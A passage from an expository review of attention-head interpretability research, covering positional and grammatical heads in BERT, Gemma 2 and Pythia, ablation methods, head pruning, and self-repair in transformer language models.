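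They then scored every head of Gemma 2 2B, a 2024 language model from Google, on prompts that listed 256 people and their favourite colours and then asked for one person's colour. Heads in early layers were mostly positional and heads in late layers more symbolic, but the balance also depended on where the answer was in the list. Symbolic behaviour dominated when it was at the beginning, and positional behaviour increased as it moved towards the end. "Positional head" can therefore describe what a head does on some inputs rather than a permanent role.

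A head can also combine symbolic and positional behaviour. Gemma 2, like most current models, encodes position by rotating pairs of entries in the query and key vectors. Some pairs rotate quickly as the position changes and others slowly. In layer 12, head 0, the slow pairs behaved symbolically and some of the faster ones positionally, so the head scored fairly high on both. Urrutia and colleagues found the same link between rotation speed and behaviour in the Qwen 2 and Llama 3 families.

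The swap test separates position from content, but it does not show whether the relevant content is a word's class, its meaning or something else. It could also mislead when applied to single words in ordinary sentences. Swapping the nouns in *The dog chased the cat* makes the cat the subject. A head that always attends to the subject would then attend to *cat* in the position where it had attended to *dog*, and would look positional. To find out whether a head follows a grammatical relation, researchers need sentences with labelled relations and a baseline that uses position alone.

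### Grammatical relations in BERT

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues ran this kind of test on the 144 heads of BERT-base in *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019). BERT, a 2018 model from Google, learns by filling in hidden words, and its heads can attend to words on either side. They used text from the *Wall Street Journal* with every dependency relation labelled.

BERT splits about 8% of the words in this text into pieces, so Clark and colleagues first converted attention between tokens into attention between words. They summed the weights going to a word's pieces and averaged the weights coming from them. For each head and each word, they then took the other word that received the most attention from that word as the head's prediction. A prediction was correct if it was the word's partner in the relation being tested. They tested both directions, from the dependent word to the word it depends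 on and the reverse.

The baseline ignores attention and always guesses the word at a fixed distance, using the best distance for each relation. For direct objects the best guess is the word two places to the left, as with *cat* and *chased* in *chased a cat*, and it is correct 40.0% of the time. The best head for each relation compares with this baseline as follows, where 8-10 means head 10 in layer 8:

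| Relation | Best head | Accuracy | Fixed offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 8-11 | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object and verb | 8-10 | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Passive auxiliary and verb | 4-10 | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Other auxiliary and verb | 4-10 | 81.1% | 71.5% |
| Possessor and thing possessed | 7-6 | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| Preposition and its object | 9-6 | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Adjective and noun | 4-10 | 75.6% | 68.3% |
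| Parts of a noun compound | 4-10 | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| Subject and verb | 8-2 | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Adverb and the word it modifies | 7-6 | 48.8% | 40.2% |
| All relations together | 7-6 | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The results for determiners and direct objects are strong evidence that some heads follow grammatical relations. The heads for both relations beat the best fixed-distance baseline by more than 40 percentage points, so position cannot explain these results.

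Other figures are less impressive when compared with a baseline that always guesses the word at a fixed position. The highest accuracy that Clark and colleagues report is 99.1%, for linking particles to their verbs (*up* to *gave* in *gave up*), but always guessing the previous word gets 91.4%. For noun compounds, the best head is 0.2 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the next word. Linking subjects to verbs, the usual example in introductory accounts, is among the weaker cases, with the best head wrong about four times in ten.

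Head 4-10 is the best head for four relations. In all four the partner is often the next word, as in *old dog*, *dog food*, *has chased* and *was chased*, so a head that always attended to the next word would do reasonably well on each. That could explain nearly all of head 4-10's success with noun compounds, but for passive auxiliaries it beats the fixed-offset baseline by 42 points. Clark and colleagues also found five heads that put more than half of their attention on the next token, and none of them is in layer 4. Head 4-10 therefore seems to combine some sensitivity to grammar with a tendency to attend to nearby words on the right, and no single relation describes it.

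The 80.5% figure also depends on what the researchers counted as correct. In *the dog's bowl*, head 7-6 marks *'s* as the possessor, while the labelled data marks *dog*. Clark and colleagues reasonably counted *'s* as correct.

Tag counts would give a quite different description of these heads. In nearly all the relations, attention runs from the dependent word to the word it depends on. Head 8-11 attends from determiners to nouns, so counting the words it attends to by tag would make it look like a noun head. Head 8-10 attends from objects to verbs, so it would look like a verb head. However, neither head attends to every noun or verb in the sentence, and the grammatical relation distinguishes the attended word from others of its class.

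No single head handles grammar as a whole. Across all relations, the best one finds the right word 34.5% of the time, against 26.3% for always guessing the next word. Clark and colleagues did much better by training a small parser on the attention weights of all 144 heads. The parser reached 61% when it gave each head a fixed weight, and 77% when it could adjust those weights to the words in question, for example by giving more weight to the determiner head for *the* and *cat*. A comparable parser that used only the words and the distance between them, without attention, reached 58%. The 2023 paper *What does Chinese BERT learn about syntactic knowledge?* reports similar results for Chinese, with 52% to 54% from attention alone and about 68% with the words added.

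Attention thus contains a good deal of grammar, but it is spread over many heads, and which heads are informative depends on the words. Choosing the right head explains only part of the rise from 61% to 77%, because the words also carry information.

### Word class can decide when a head acts

Head 8-10 shows that word class can affect a head's attention even when the head's function is not to identify word class. In this head, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that are not nouns attend mostly to a separator token. Clark and colleagues suggest that attention to the separator is null attention, which occurs because the head's function does not apply to these words.

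Their measurements support this reading. More than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to separators, although a token that occurs twice in 128 tokens would receive only about 1/64 if attention were spread evenly. They also calculated how much a small change in each attention weight would affect BERT's predictions. From layer 5 onwards, changing attention to separators had very little effect.

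Being a noun appears to be a condition for head 8-10 to act, and the noun's relation to the verb determines where the head attends. The 86.8% does not show how strict the condition is, because Clark and colleagues computed it over direct objects only. It does not measure how often the head also attends to a verb from a subject or another noun. A head that linked every noun to the nearest verb might score well on direct objects without distinguishing them from subjects.

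Word class can also appear in the output of a positional head. Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann (2019), in *EXBERT*, examined head 2-0 of BERT (numbered from 0), which attends to the next word. They took its output at *of* in *the din of her city* and searched *The Wizard of Oz* for the head's most similar outputs. In all 50 matches the head was again attending to the next word. The matches tended to be prepositions, followed by possessives like *her*. The vector at *her* presumably already held information about its neighbours, which the head copied along with the rest. This is only one example from a demonstration of a visualisation tool.

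### Checks on other models

Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, repeated the test on larger models with 384 heads each, using different text and a different labelling scheme. The models were BERT-large and RoBERTa, a model with the same design that Facebook AI trained for longer and on more data. The researchers ignored the direction of each relation. They also added a second baseline, a copy of BERT-large with random, untrained weights, because the best of 384 heads might do well by chance.

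| Relation | BERT-large | RoBERTa | Fixed offset | Untrained BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 96.3% | 74.4% | 56.7% | 12.6% |
| Direct object | 86.4% | 69.3% | 40.5% | 12.9% |
| Adjective | 84.0% | 79.3% | 78.7% | 11.1% |
| Adverb | 62.6% | 58.5% | 57.6% | 11.8% |
| Subject | 60.7% | 50.2% | 40.4% | 16.8% |

These BERT figures are for the uncased model, which ignores capital letters. They agree closely with the earlier ones. The best heads beat the fixed-offset baseline by a wide margin on direct objects and determiners, by a moderate margin on subjects, and only slightly on adjectives and adverbs. The untrained model's low scores show that picking the best head for each relation does little by itself to raise scores.

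RoBERTa fits the idea of grammatical heads less well than BERT does. It generally did better than BERT on language tasks, but its best heads were less accurate for every relation in the table, by 22 points for determiners. Evidently a model can do well without heads that match the labelled relations as closely as BERT's do. Htut and colleagues also tried to build complete sentence structures from single heads. The results were not much better than linking each word to its neighbour, even though they gave the method the correct word to start from in every sentence.

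The overlap found between grammatical and positional heads depends on the test. In *The heads hypothesis*, Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021) divided a head's average attention to the words relevant to a role by its average attention to all words. They assigned the head that role if the ratio was reliably above a threshold over many texts, and a head could have several roles. In BERT-base, on average 70.9% of the heads with a grammatical role were also local heads, which attend to nearby words. Subject and object heads overlapped with heads for the next and previous word.

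This ratio test is easier to pass than a comparison with a fixed offset. Suppose a head always attends to the previous token in texts of 20 tokens, and the previous token is the subject for 40% of verbs. The ratio for the subject role is 20 for those verbs and 0 for the others, which averages to 8 even though the head does not use grammar. The 70.9% therefore probably includes some purely positional heads. The figure is still a useful warning that a head can pass a statistical test for a grammatical role because of position alone.

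In *Evidence Against Syntactic Encapsulation in Large Language Models*, McGee, Zhang and Blank (2026) applied a stricter criterion, counting a head as specialised for a relation only if it beat the fixed offset by at least 10 percentage points. Eight of the 14 individual relations that Clark and colleagues list for BERT would meet this criterion. Those for adjectives, adverbs and noun compounds would not. McGee and colleagues found heads that met it in BERT, GPT-2 small and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a 2023 Meta model with 1,024 heads. In the two left-to-right models, GPT-2 and Llama 2, they could test only relations in which the attending word comes second.

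They then tested whether these heads respond to grammar alone by comparing pairs of sentences in which the same relation joined either a plausible or an implausible combination of words. An example would be *The dog chased the cat* and *The dog chased the idea*, where *cat* and *idea* are both nouns and both direct objects, in the same position. In nearly all the cases they tested, the head gave less attention to the relation when the combination was implausible. Heads that pass the test against position are therefore also sensitive to meaning, so "direct-object head" is an approximation, like "noun head".

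Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, tested whether a model needs attention between grammatically related words by training versions of BERT-base with a penalty for it. After 100,000 training steps, these models chose the grammatical sentence from a pair 67% of the time, against 74% for normally trained ones (guessing would give 50%). Because many related words are neighbours, the penalty also discourages heads from reading the previous or next word, which may account for some of the seven-point loss. Rewarding attention between related words throughout training left the score at 74% and made the models worse at predicting hidden words.

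### Heads that find the word that settles a meaning

Rivière and Trott's 2025 study of ambiguous words in the Pythia models separates position from word class more carefully than most. Their main sentences use nouns such as *lamb*, which means an animal in *friendly lamb* and meat in *marinated lamb*. People had rated how closely related the noun's uses were in pairs of these sentences. Rivière and Trott measured how much of the variation in these ratings the model's vectors could explain ($R^2$), and looked for heads whose attention to the disambiguating word, such as *marinated*, rose during training as $R^2$ rose.

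In Pythia-14M, this pointed to heads 1 and 2 in layer 3 (counting heads and layers from 1). But the helpful word in these sentences comes directly before the noun, so a previous-token head would attend to it too. Rivière and Trott checked for this in two ways. First, they subtracted each head's general attention to the previous token. At some stage of training, each head attended to the helpful word more than to previous tokens in general, but by the end only head 2 did.

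They then changed the phrase to *friendly sort of lamb*. Head 1 still attended to *friendly*, but head 2 switched mainly to *of*, the new previous token. Head 2 had passed the first check at the end of training, but it failed this one. It seems to be a previous-token head that responds somewhat more strongly to modifiers, which the original sentences could not have shown.

The heads responsible for the small model's near-complete split between helpful verbs and helpful nouns were mostly in layer 6 and barely overlapped with the two in layer 3. In *He swung the bat* and *The pond was drained*, the helpful word (*swung* or *pond*) is two places before the ambiguous one (*bat* or *drained*), so distance alone would not explain the split. Grammatical relation could, because *bat* is the object of *swung*, whereas *pond* is the subject of *was drained*.

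Some heads in Pythia-410M are less tied to one kind of sentence. Eleven of its 384 heads attended to the helpful modifier more than to previous tokens in general, and several still attended to it after *sort of* was inserted. Layer 1, head 14 did both, and was also among the heads that attended to the helpful word whatever its class, though more strongly for some classes than others.

Rivière and Trott also tested whether the models need these heads. They disrupted a head's attention by setting its query and key matrices to zero, which makes it average evenly over the tokens available to it. In a second version, they instead reset these matrices to their values after the first step of training. For comparison, they did the same to other heads in the same layers.

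In Pythia-14M, setting the matrices of the two heads to zero, singly or together, reduced $R^2$ in layer 3 by 0.03 more than disrupting the comparison heads did. Relative to the intact model's $R^2$, the extra loss was 21 percentage points. Setting the matrices to their early-training values instead gave extra losses of 0.05 and 33 points. These figures are averages over training. Disrupting head 1 did more harm early in training and disrupting head 2 did more harm later, as if head 2 had partly taken over from head 1.

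In Pythia-410M, Rivière and Trott chose the six heads that had done best across the checks. Averaged over all layers, disrupting these heads reduced $R^2$ by only 0.001 more than disrupting the comparison heads. The effect was largest in the first half of the model and absent in layer 24, whose vectors best matched the ratings. These heads had the broadest role, but they were much less necessary than the narrower heads in the small model. Rivière and Trott suggest that other heads may do overlapping work, since the larger model has 16 times as many.

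The ablations used only the original sentences, in which the helpful modifier comes directly before the noun. They show that Pythia-14M relies on two heads when position and grammar coincide in this way. They do not test whether the model needs the heads that attend to helpful verbs to interpret *He swung the bat*, or whether it needs the heads that attend to helpful nouns.

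## What removing heads shows

An attention pattern shows where a head reads, but not whether the rest of the model uses what the head writes. To find that out, researchers remove the head and measure what changes. In the models they have tested, most heads can be removed one at a time with little effect, including many with a clear linguistic pattern. This can happen because the head does nothing, or because other parts of the model make up for the loss.

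### Why a pattern is not evidence of use

A striking attention pattern can still not affect the model's output, even when the attended tokens have sizeable value vectors. Later layers may not use what the head writes, or another component may already have added the same information.

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces these doubts to two 2019 studies. Jain and Wallace found that very different attention weights could lead to the same prediction. Serrano and Smith found that removing the most attended tokens often changed little.

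Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, searched BERT-base for heads that link a word describing a situation to the participants in it, as *agitated* links to *he* in *He was becoming agitated*. They excluded sentences where the two words were adjacent, so that a head that always attends to the previous token would not qualify. Two of the 144 heads stood out, with average attention weights of about 0.2 on these links. They then trained BERT further on seven language tasks, such as judging whether two questions mean the same, and disabled each of the two heads in turn. Accuracy did not fall on any task. The tasks may not depend on these links, but the attention weights alone did not indicate that.

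### Ways of switching off a head

A layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so a researcher can remove a head by multiplying its term by a mask $\xi_h$ that is either 1 or 0:

$$\text{MultiHead} = \sum_h \xi_h\,\text{head}_h W^O_h$$

Setting a head's mask to 0 is called zero ablation. Its weakness is that it removes everything the head contributes, including its average output. Suppose a head's output along some direction of the residual stream varies between 4 and 6, depending on the text, and later layers have adapted to a value of around 5. Zero ablation replaces the output with 0, a value that may never have occurred in training. The model may then get worse because the value is unfamiliar, rather than because it lacks the head's information.

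Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over many texts. If the output varies between 4 and 6 and averages 5, ablation fixes it at 5. This tests whether the model needs the part of the output that depends on the text, so it misses a head whose contribution is useful but constant. The average may also be a value the head never produces, such as 5 for a head that outputs 0 on half the texts and 10 on the other half.

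Resample ablation avoids this by replacing a head's output with its output on an unrelated text. These values are realistic for that head, but they carry information about the wrong text, so the results are noisy and researchers have to average over many replacements.

Kovaleva and colleagues used a milder method, giving every token in the text the same attention weight. The head still outputs the average of all the value vectors, so this tests whether the model depends on the head's learned pattern, not whether it depends on the head itself. Rivière and Trott disrupted heads in the Pythia models in much the same way.

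The choice of method can change the result. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, compared zero, mean and resample ablation on a head in the last layer of Pythia-160m. Zero ablation sometimes raised the score of the correct next word, even where the head had been contributing to it. Before predicting a word, the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Removing a head's output often makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies the other components' outputs. Mean and resample ablation can have this effect too, but zero ablation can change the size of the stream more.

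Learned gates remove heads while the model continues to train. Each gate multiplies one head's output by an adjustable number between 0 and 1, and a penalty pushes these numbers towards 0. The result shows how few heads the model can manage with once it has adapted to losing the others. Because the remaining heads may have changed during this training, the result does not show which heads the original model used.

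### Removing one head at a time

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, applied zero ablation to two trained models: a large English-to-French transformer with 16 heads per attention layer, and a BERT-base model trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

The intact translation model scored 36.05 BLEU. Removing a single head changed this score significantly for only eight of the encoder's 96 self-attention heads, and four of those removals improved it. With 96 tests at the 1% level, about one would appear significant by chance. The most harmful removal lowered the score by 0.53 BLEU, and the most helpful raised it by 0.24. Most of BERT's heads could also be removed individually with little effect on performance.

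Michel and colleagues repeated the removals on a second test set from a different domain, and the results partly carried over. In both models, the effects of removing each head correlated with the original effects at more than 0.5, so the heads that mattered most on one set tended to matter most on the other.

They also tried keeping only the best head in one layer at a time. In BERT, this lowered accuracy by at most 0.96 percentage points, and no drop was statistically significant. Most layers of the translation model also worked adequately with one head. The clear exception was the last layer of encoder-decoder attention, where the decoder attends to the source sentence. Reducing that layer to one head lowered the BLEU score by 13.56 points.

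Kovaleva and colleagues found that disabling certain heads improved BERT's performance on all seven tasks they tested. The largest gain from disabling a single head ranged from 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points, depending on the task. Disabling the entire first layer raised accuracy by 3.2 points on a task that involves judging whether one text follows from another. These figures probably overstate the benefit, because the largest gain among 144 heads on a given dataset will be partly luck. They still show that the learned patterns of some heads contributed little or nothing to these tasks.

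The most direct evidence on word class comes from the follow-up to the study that found heads in summarisation models leaning towards nouns, verbs and punctuation. In *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization*, Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2019) switched off each head in turn and compared 1,000 summaries with those of the intact model. Removing any single head, whatever word class it favoured, did not significantly change the ROUGE-1 score, except for one head explicitly trained to copy words from the article.

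If removing a noun-leaning head made the model occasionally choose a slightly worse noun, the ROUGE-1 score might barely change. The result shows that the model could perform this task without the head, but not that the head had no effect on nouns.

### Removing many heads at once

If each head were dispensable on its own merits, removing many of them together should also do little harm. Michel and colleagues tested this by ranking all the heads in a model by how sensitive the model's loss (its prediction error) was to each head's mask:

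$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

The derivative measures how much the loss on text $x$ changes when the mask moves slightly away from 1. Taking the absolute value prevents texts where the head helps from cancelling texts where it hurts. Michel and colleagues then removed the heads in steps of 10%, starting with the least important, without retraining.

The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads, and BERT about 40%, before performance noticeably suffered, and removing more made it drop sharply. How many heads the translation model could lose also depended on the type of attention. Removing more than 60% of its encoder-decoder heads was catastrophic for performance, but the model still scored around 30 BLEU with only 20% of its encoder self-attention heads.

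That is still a loss of about 6 BLEU, which the single removals would not have predicted. Michel and colleagues list the change in BLEU from removing each of the encoder's 96 heads on its own, and these changes add up to a *gain* of about 2.5. If the effects were independent, the model would translate better with no encoder attention. Many of these heads must therefore be dispensable only while others remain.

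Heads also become unequal in importance during training. Michel and colleagues removed heads from a smaller German-to-English model at different points in its training. After the first two passes through the data, performance fell steadily as they removed more heads, so most heads were about equally important. From the tenth pass on, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85% to 90% of the BLEU score.

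### Pruning with learned gates

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, came closest to testing whether specialised heads matter more than others. They trained transformers to translate from English to Russian, German and French on text from the WMT translation competition, and another English-to-Russian model on film and television subtitles. The encoder had 48 heads, eight in each of its six layers.

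Voita and colleagues found the important heads by tracing the score of each predicted word back through the model and dividing the credit among the components that contributed to it. In every layer, a few heads received much more credit than the rest. The researchers looked at what these heads attended to and identified three roles.

A head counted as positional if its largest attention weight went to the same relative position at least 90% of the time, which in practice was always the previous or next token. A head counted as syntactic if its largest weight fell on the correct word for a grammatical relation at least 10% more often than a fixed-offset guess would. The four relations tested, each in both directions, were subjects, direct objects, and the links from adjectives and adverbs to the words they modify. The third role was attending to rare words, and one head in the first layer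 of every model did this. In the subtitles model, that head attended to the rarest token in 66% of the sentences that contained a reasonably rare one.

The accuracy of the syntactic heads varied with the training text. The best head for finding a verb's subject was right 45% of the time in the English-to-Russian WMT model (against 35% for the fixed offset) and 77% in the subtitles model (against 45%). Voita and colleagues suggest that this is because subtitles contain many more first- and second-person subjects, which affect the form of the Russian verb. None of their three roles is a part of speech, so a head that favoured nouns would have gone unlabelled unless it also met the criteria for one of those roles.

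They then added a gate $g_i$ to each encoder head and continued training with a new objective:

$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_i \bigl(1 - P(g_i = 0)\bigr)$$

The first term is the usual translation loss. The sum is the expected number of open gates, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each one. Roughly, a head stays only if closing its gate would raise the translation loss by more than $\lambda$, so a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer heads.

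The formula contains probabilities because a count of open gates jumps from one whole number to the next, which gives training no gradient. Voita and colleagues instead drew each gate's value at random from a distribution between 0 and 1 that can also produce exactly 0 or exactly 1. As training adjusts each head's distribution, the probability that its gate is open changes smoothly. By the end, nearly all gates were either fully open or fully closed, so the researchers could delete the heads with closed gates. They kept the decoder fixed throughout so that it could not compensate for the deleted heads.

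On the English-to-Russian WMT data, pruning 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered the score by only 0.15 BLEU. On the subtitle data, keeping four heads was enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU of the full model.

The specialised heads were removed last. When the subtitles model had only 17 encoder heads left, those heads still performed every role that Voita and colleagues had identified. Kadem and Zheng list positional heads among the least important in Voita and colleagues' study, but Voita and colleagues reported the opposite.

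With fewer heads left, some positional heads in the subtitles model started to track grammatical relations as well, and some heads ended up with several roles. This complicates the claim that pruning reveals the important heads of the original model. A head may survive because its original role was important, or because it could acquire other roles during the extra training.

The extra training also explains much of the apparent conflict with Michel and colleagues. Both studies reduced an encoder to about a fifth of its self-attention heads. BLEU fell by about 6 points without retraining and by 0.15 with it. The comparison is rough because the models and the methods of choosing heads differ, but the gap is large. It suggests that retraining can fit the information from many heads into a few.

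In a further experiment, Voita and colleagues pruned all three kinds of attention together. For each pruned model, they also trained a new one from scratch with the same number of heads in each layer. The full WMT model had 144 heads and scored 29.6 BLEU. The smaller models scored as follows:

| Encoder heads | Decoder self-attention heads | Encoder-decoder heads | Total | Pruned | From scratch |
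|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 31 | 30 | 75 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
| 12 | 21 | 25 | 58 | 29.36 | 28.95 |
| 8 | 13 | 15 | 36 | 29.06 | 28.56 |
| 5 | 9 | 12 | 26 | 28.90 | 28.41 |

The pruned models did better every time, by up to 0.50 BLEU. Voita and colleagues conclude that heads are less likely to learn important roles when there are few of them from the start. The surplus heads may therefore be useful during training even if the finished model can do without them. Part of the advantage might also come from the pruned models' additional training.

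### Whether specialised heads matter more

Baan and colleagues applied the same gates to their summarisation model and only partly confirmed this finding. They could prune 34 of the 64 heads they studied, with ROUGE-1 falling from 38.76 to 38.67. All the positional heads survived and made up almost half of the remaining 30. These 30 heads were less selective by part of speech than those of the full model.

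One of the removed heads attended to place names. It was among the easiest to interpret, and the researchers had expected it to help with summaries of news articles. Their second model, which was equally good but trained from a different seed, had no such head.

Individual heads became more important after the pruning. In the full model, only removing the copying head had made a significant difference, but in the pruned model, removing each of six heads on its own significantly lowered the score. Most of these heads were strongly positional.

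Baan and colleagues then tried to make the heads more specialised. They replaced the softmax in most heads with sparsemax, which can set attention weights to exactly zero. The encoder's heads could put zero weight on 97% of tokens without hurting performance, and heads throughout the model became more selective by word class. Removing any one of nine heads now had a significant effect, so sharper preferences seemed to make single heads matter more.

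However, this model could lose even more heads, 43 of 64, and still score almost the same. Most of the remaining heads were again positional. The encoder head with the strongest preference for a word class also remained, but it attended almost exclusively to the word *the*. Baan and colleagues doubt that attending to *the* is relevant to summarising.

Both pruning studies provide evidence that positional heads are important. The evidence that syntactic heads are important comes from translation, where a model has to infer the grammar of the source sentence to produce correct forms in the target language. Neither study found that heads favouring a particular part of speech were especially important.

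### Self-repair

The single-head results are harder to interpret because later layers can make up for some of the loss as the model processes the text, without retraining. This is called self-repair. For example, removing a head in layer 5 changes the residual stream that later layers receive, which may change their outputs.

Measuring it requires two quantities. The model computes its score for each possible next token, called a logit, from the sum in the final residual stream. A researcher can therefore work out how much one head's output adds to the logit of the correct token while everything else stays the same. This is the head's direct effect. The other quantity is the change in the logit when the head is actually removed and the later layers are free to respond. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the difference:

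$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The later layers have made up for 60% of the loss.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, named the phenomenon after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. They studied a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They used resample ablation to remove whole attention layers rather than single heads. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer than it had in the intact model.

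Feed-forward layers late in the model also responded. They often reduced the score of the most likely answer, but reduced it less when an attention layer that supported the answer was missing. In the middle layers, where self-repair was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

The Chinchilla model showed self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. Some researchers had suspected that dropout caused self-repair, but it cannot be the only cause. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself may occasionally break a component, which would favour models that can compensate for the loss.

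Rushing and Nanda removed single heads from models running on ordinary text, including a million tokens from Pythia-1B's training data, to see whether the rest of the model would compensate. They found compensation in several model families, mostly in the later layers. It was incomplete on average and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the model overcompensated, so its prediction improved.

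Rushing and Nanda's most important finding about redundancy is that self-repair often does not involve another head taking over. Removing heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B still led to some self-repair, although no attention or feed-forward layer comes after them. The final rescaling of the residual stream caused it. They estimate that the rescaling accounts for up to about 30% of self-repair, but treat the figure only as a rough guide.

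Another cause of self-repair is that some neurons in the feed-forward layers partly cancel what a head wrote. If a head adds 1 to the correct logit and later neurons subtract 0.7 in response, the net contribution is 0.3. Removing the head also removes the cancellation, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The formula then gives a self-repair of 0.7, although nothing has replaced the head.

This cancelling also happens in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that adjacent layers systematically reverse part of each other's output in five of the seven model families they studied, including Llama 3 and Qwen2. The stronger a layer's output, the stronger the correction from the next. However, they studied whole layers and found no such pattern in GPT-2, where Rushing and Nanda did find self-repair. The correction can therefore be only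 part of the explanation for self-repair.

Sometimes one head does stand in for another. In a 2022 study of GPT-2 small, Kevin Wang and colleagues tested sentences whose next word should be the name of a recipient, such as *Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to*. Some heads normally copy the right name, and when the researchers removed them, "backup" heads in later layers copied it instead. Rushing and Nanda point out that the backup heads also copy names in the intact model on other texts, so they seemed inactive only because of the sentences tested.

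### Groups of heads that copy

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, removed a group of related heads from GPT-2 small to see how much the model's ability to copy from earlier in the text depended on them. Five known induction heads help the model do this. Each prompt was a block of 128 random tokens, repeated exactly. The first block is unpredictable, but a model can predict the second by copying, so Wang measured the ability as the difference in loss between the two.

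Replacing the outputs of the five induction heads with their averages reduced this ability by 60.8%. Wang had also grouped GPT-2's heads based only on how well the directions one head writes to match those another reads from. One group of 30 heads contained all five induction heads, and removing it reduced the ability by 94.7%. Removing 30 other randomly chosen heads from the same layers typically reduced it by only 1.9%.

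Copying therefore depends on more than the five heads that researchers had identified by their behaviour. Wang describes the rest of the group as redundant machinery whose parts each have almost no effect alone. But some of these heads may instead prepare information for other heads. Removing them would reduce copying even though they are not substitutes for an induction head.

The 39.2% that remains without the five induction heads could come from other heads that contributed to copying all along, or from heads that increased their contribution once the five were gone. Rushing and Nanda informally observe that induction heads and previous-token heads do not seem to undergo self-repair. If that holds in GPT-2, the first explanation is more likely. A direct test would compare the other heads' contributions before and after the removal.

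### Spare capacity or shared function

There are two possible explanations for why models can do without many of their heads. One is spare capacity, where the model has more heads than it needs and some do nothing useful. The other is shared function, where several heads contribute to the same job or can replace one another.

The two explanations predict different results when researchers remove heads together. Suppose that a certain job is worth 2 points on some test, and that heads A and B are the only candidates for doing it:

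| Situation | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both heads are idle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each head does half the job | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Both heads do the job and either is enough | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| A does the job and B takes over only if A is missing | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Single removals give the same result in three of these four situations. Removing both heads identifies the idle pair. To distinguish the last two situations, researchers would have to check whether B already contributes in the intact model. They could also remove A while holding all later components at their original values, which prevents self-repair and shows what A itself added.

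In Michel and colleagues' translation model, only 8 of the 96 encoder heads had a significant effect when removed alone. If the other 88 had been idle, removing 80% of the encoder heads together would not have lowered the model's BLEU score, but the score fell by about 6 points. Spare capacity therefore cannot be the full explanation for this model. The results for copying in GPT-2 also suggest that heads within the group of 30 share a function.

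Some heads may still be unnecessary, at least for a given task. Thirty random heads in GPT-2 small contributed almost nothing to copying, and some of BERT's learned patterns made its answers worse. But as the backup heads show, a head that contributes little on one test may matter on another. Researchers can only establish that a head is unnecessary by removing it along with any heads that might take over its function, then testing the model on a wide range of texts.

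None of these studies has done this for parts of speech. Baan and colleagues removed their noun-leaning heads one at a time and judged the effect by the quality of whole summaries. A better test would remove all the heads with a strong preference for nouns together, compare the result with removing the same number of other heads from the same layers, and measure the effect on nouns separately from the effect on other words.

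## Whether different language tasks depend on different heads

Researchers can test whether language tasks depend on different heads by finding the heads each task needs and comparing the sets. In BERT, part-of-speech tagging needed largely the same heads as four other linguistic tasks. If heads specialised by linguistic task, telling nouns from verbs would need a different set of heads from working out who did what to whom. Some newer models have a few heads that matter mainly for one ability, but these abilities, such as arithmetic, are much broader than recognising a part of speech.

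### Five linguistic tasks in BERT

He and Choi (2021), in *The Stem Cell Hypothesis*, compared part-of-speech tagging with four other tasks. Named entity recognition finds and labels names, dates and amounts. Dependency parsing finds the grammatical links between words, while constituency parsing divides a sentence into nested phrases. Semantic role labelling identifies who did what to whom.

For each task, they further trained the same pre-trained BERT-base model on that task alone, while learned gates like those of Voita and colleagues closed the heads that the task did not need. They ran each task three times with different seeds. For tagging, the model kept an average of 40.5% of its 144 heads, or about 58, and remained as accurate as with all of them.

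| Task | Heads kept | Score with all heads | Score after pruning | Correlation with tagging | Consistency between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 40.5% | 98.32 | 98.35 | – | 0.76 |
| Constituency parsing | 44.9% | 94.43 | 94.24 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Named entities | 49.8% | 89.04 | 89.05 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Dependency parsing | 50.0% | 94.24 | 94.22 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Semantic roles | 53.2% | 82.93 | 83.11 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

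The tasks use different scoring measures, so the scores are comparable only within a row. For each task, He and Choi averaged how far each head's gate stayed open over the three runs, then correlated these averages between tasks across the 144 heads. Tagging's averages correlated with those of the other tasks at 0.73 to 0.84. Dependency parsing and semantic role labelling had the highest correlation, at 0.91.

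A model trained and pruned for all five tasks together also suggests that the tasks share heads. If the heads for each task had been selected independently, the five tasks would have used about 96% of the heads between them. The joint model kept only 50.7% and scored at most 0.34 points below the separate pruned models.

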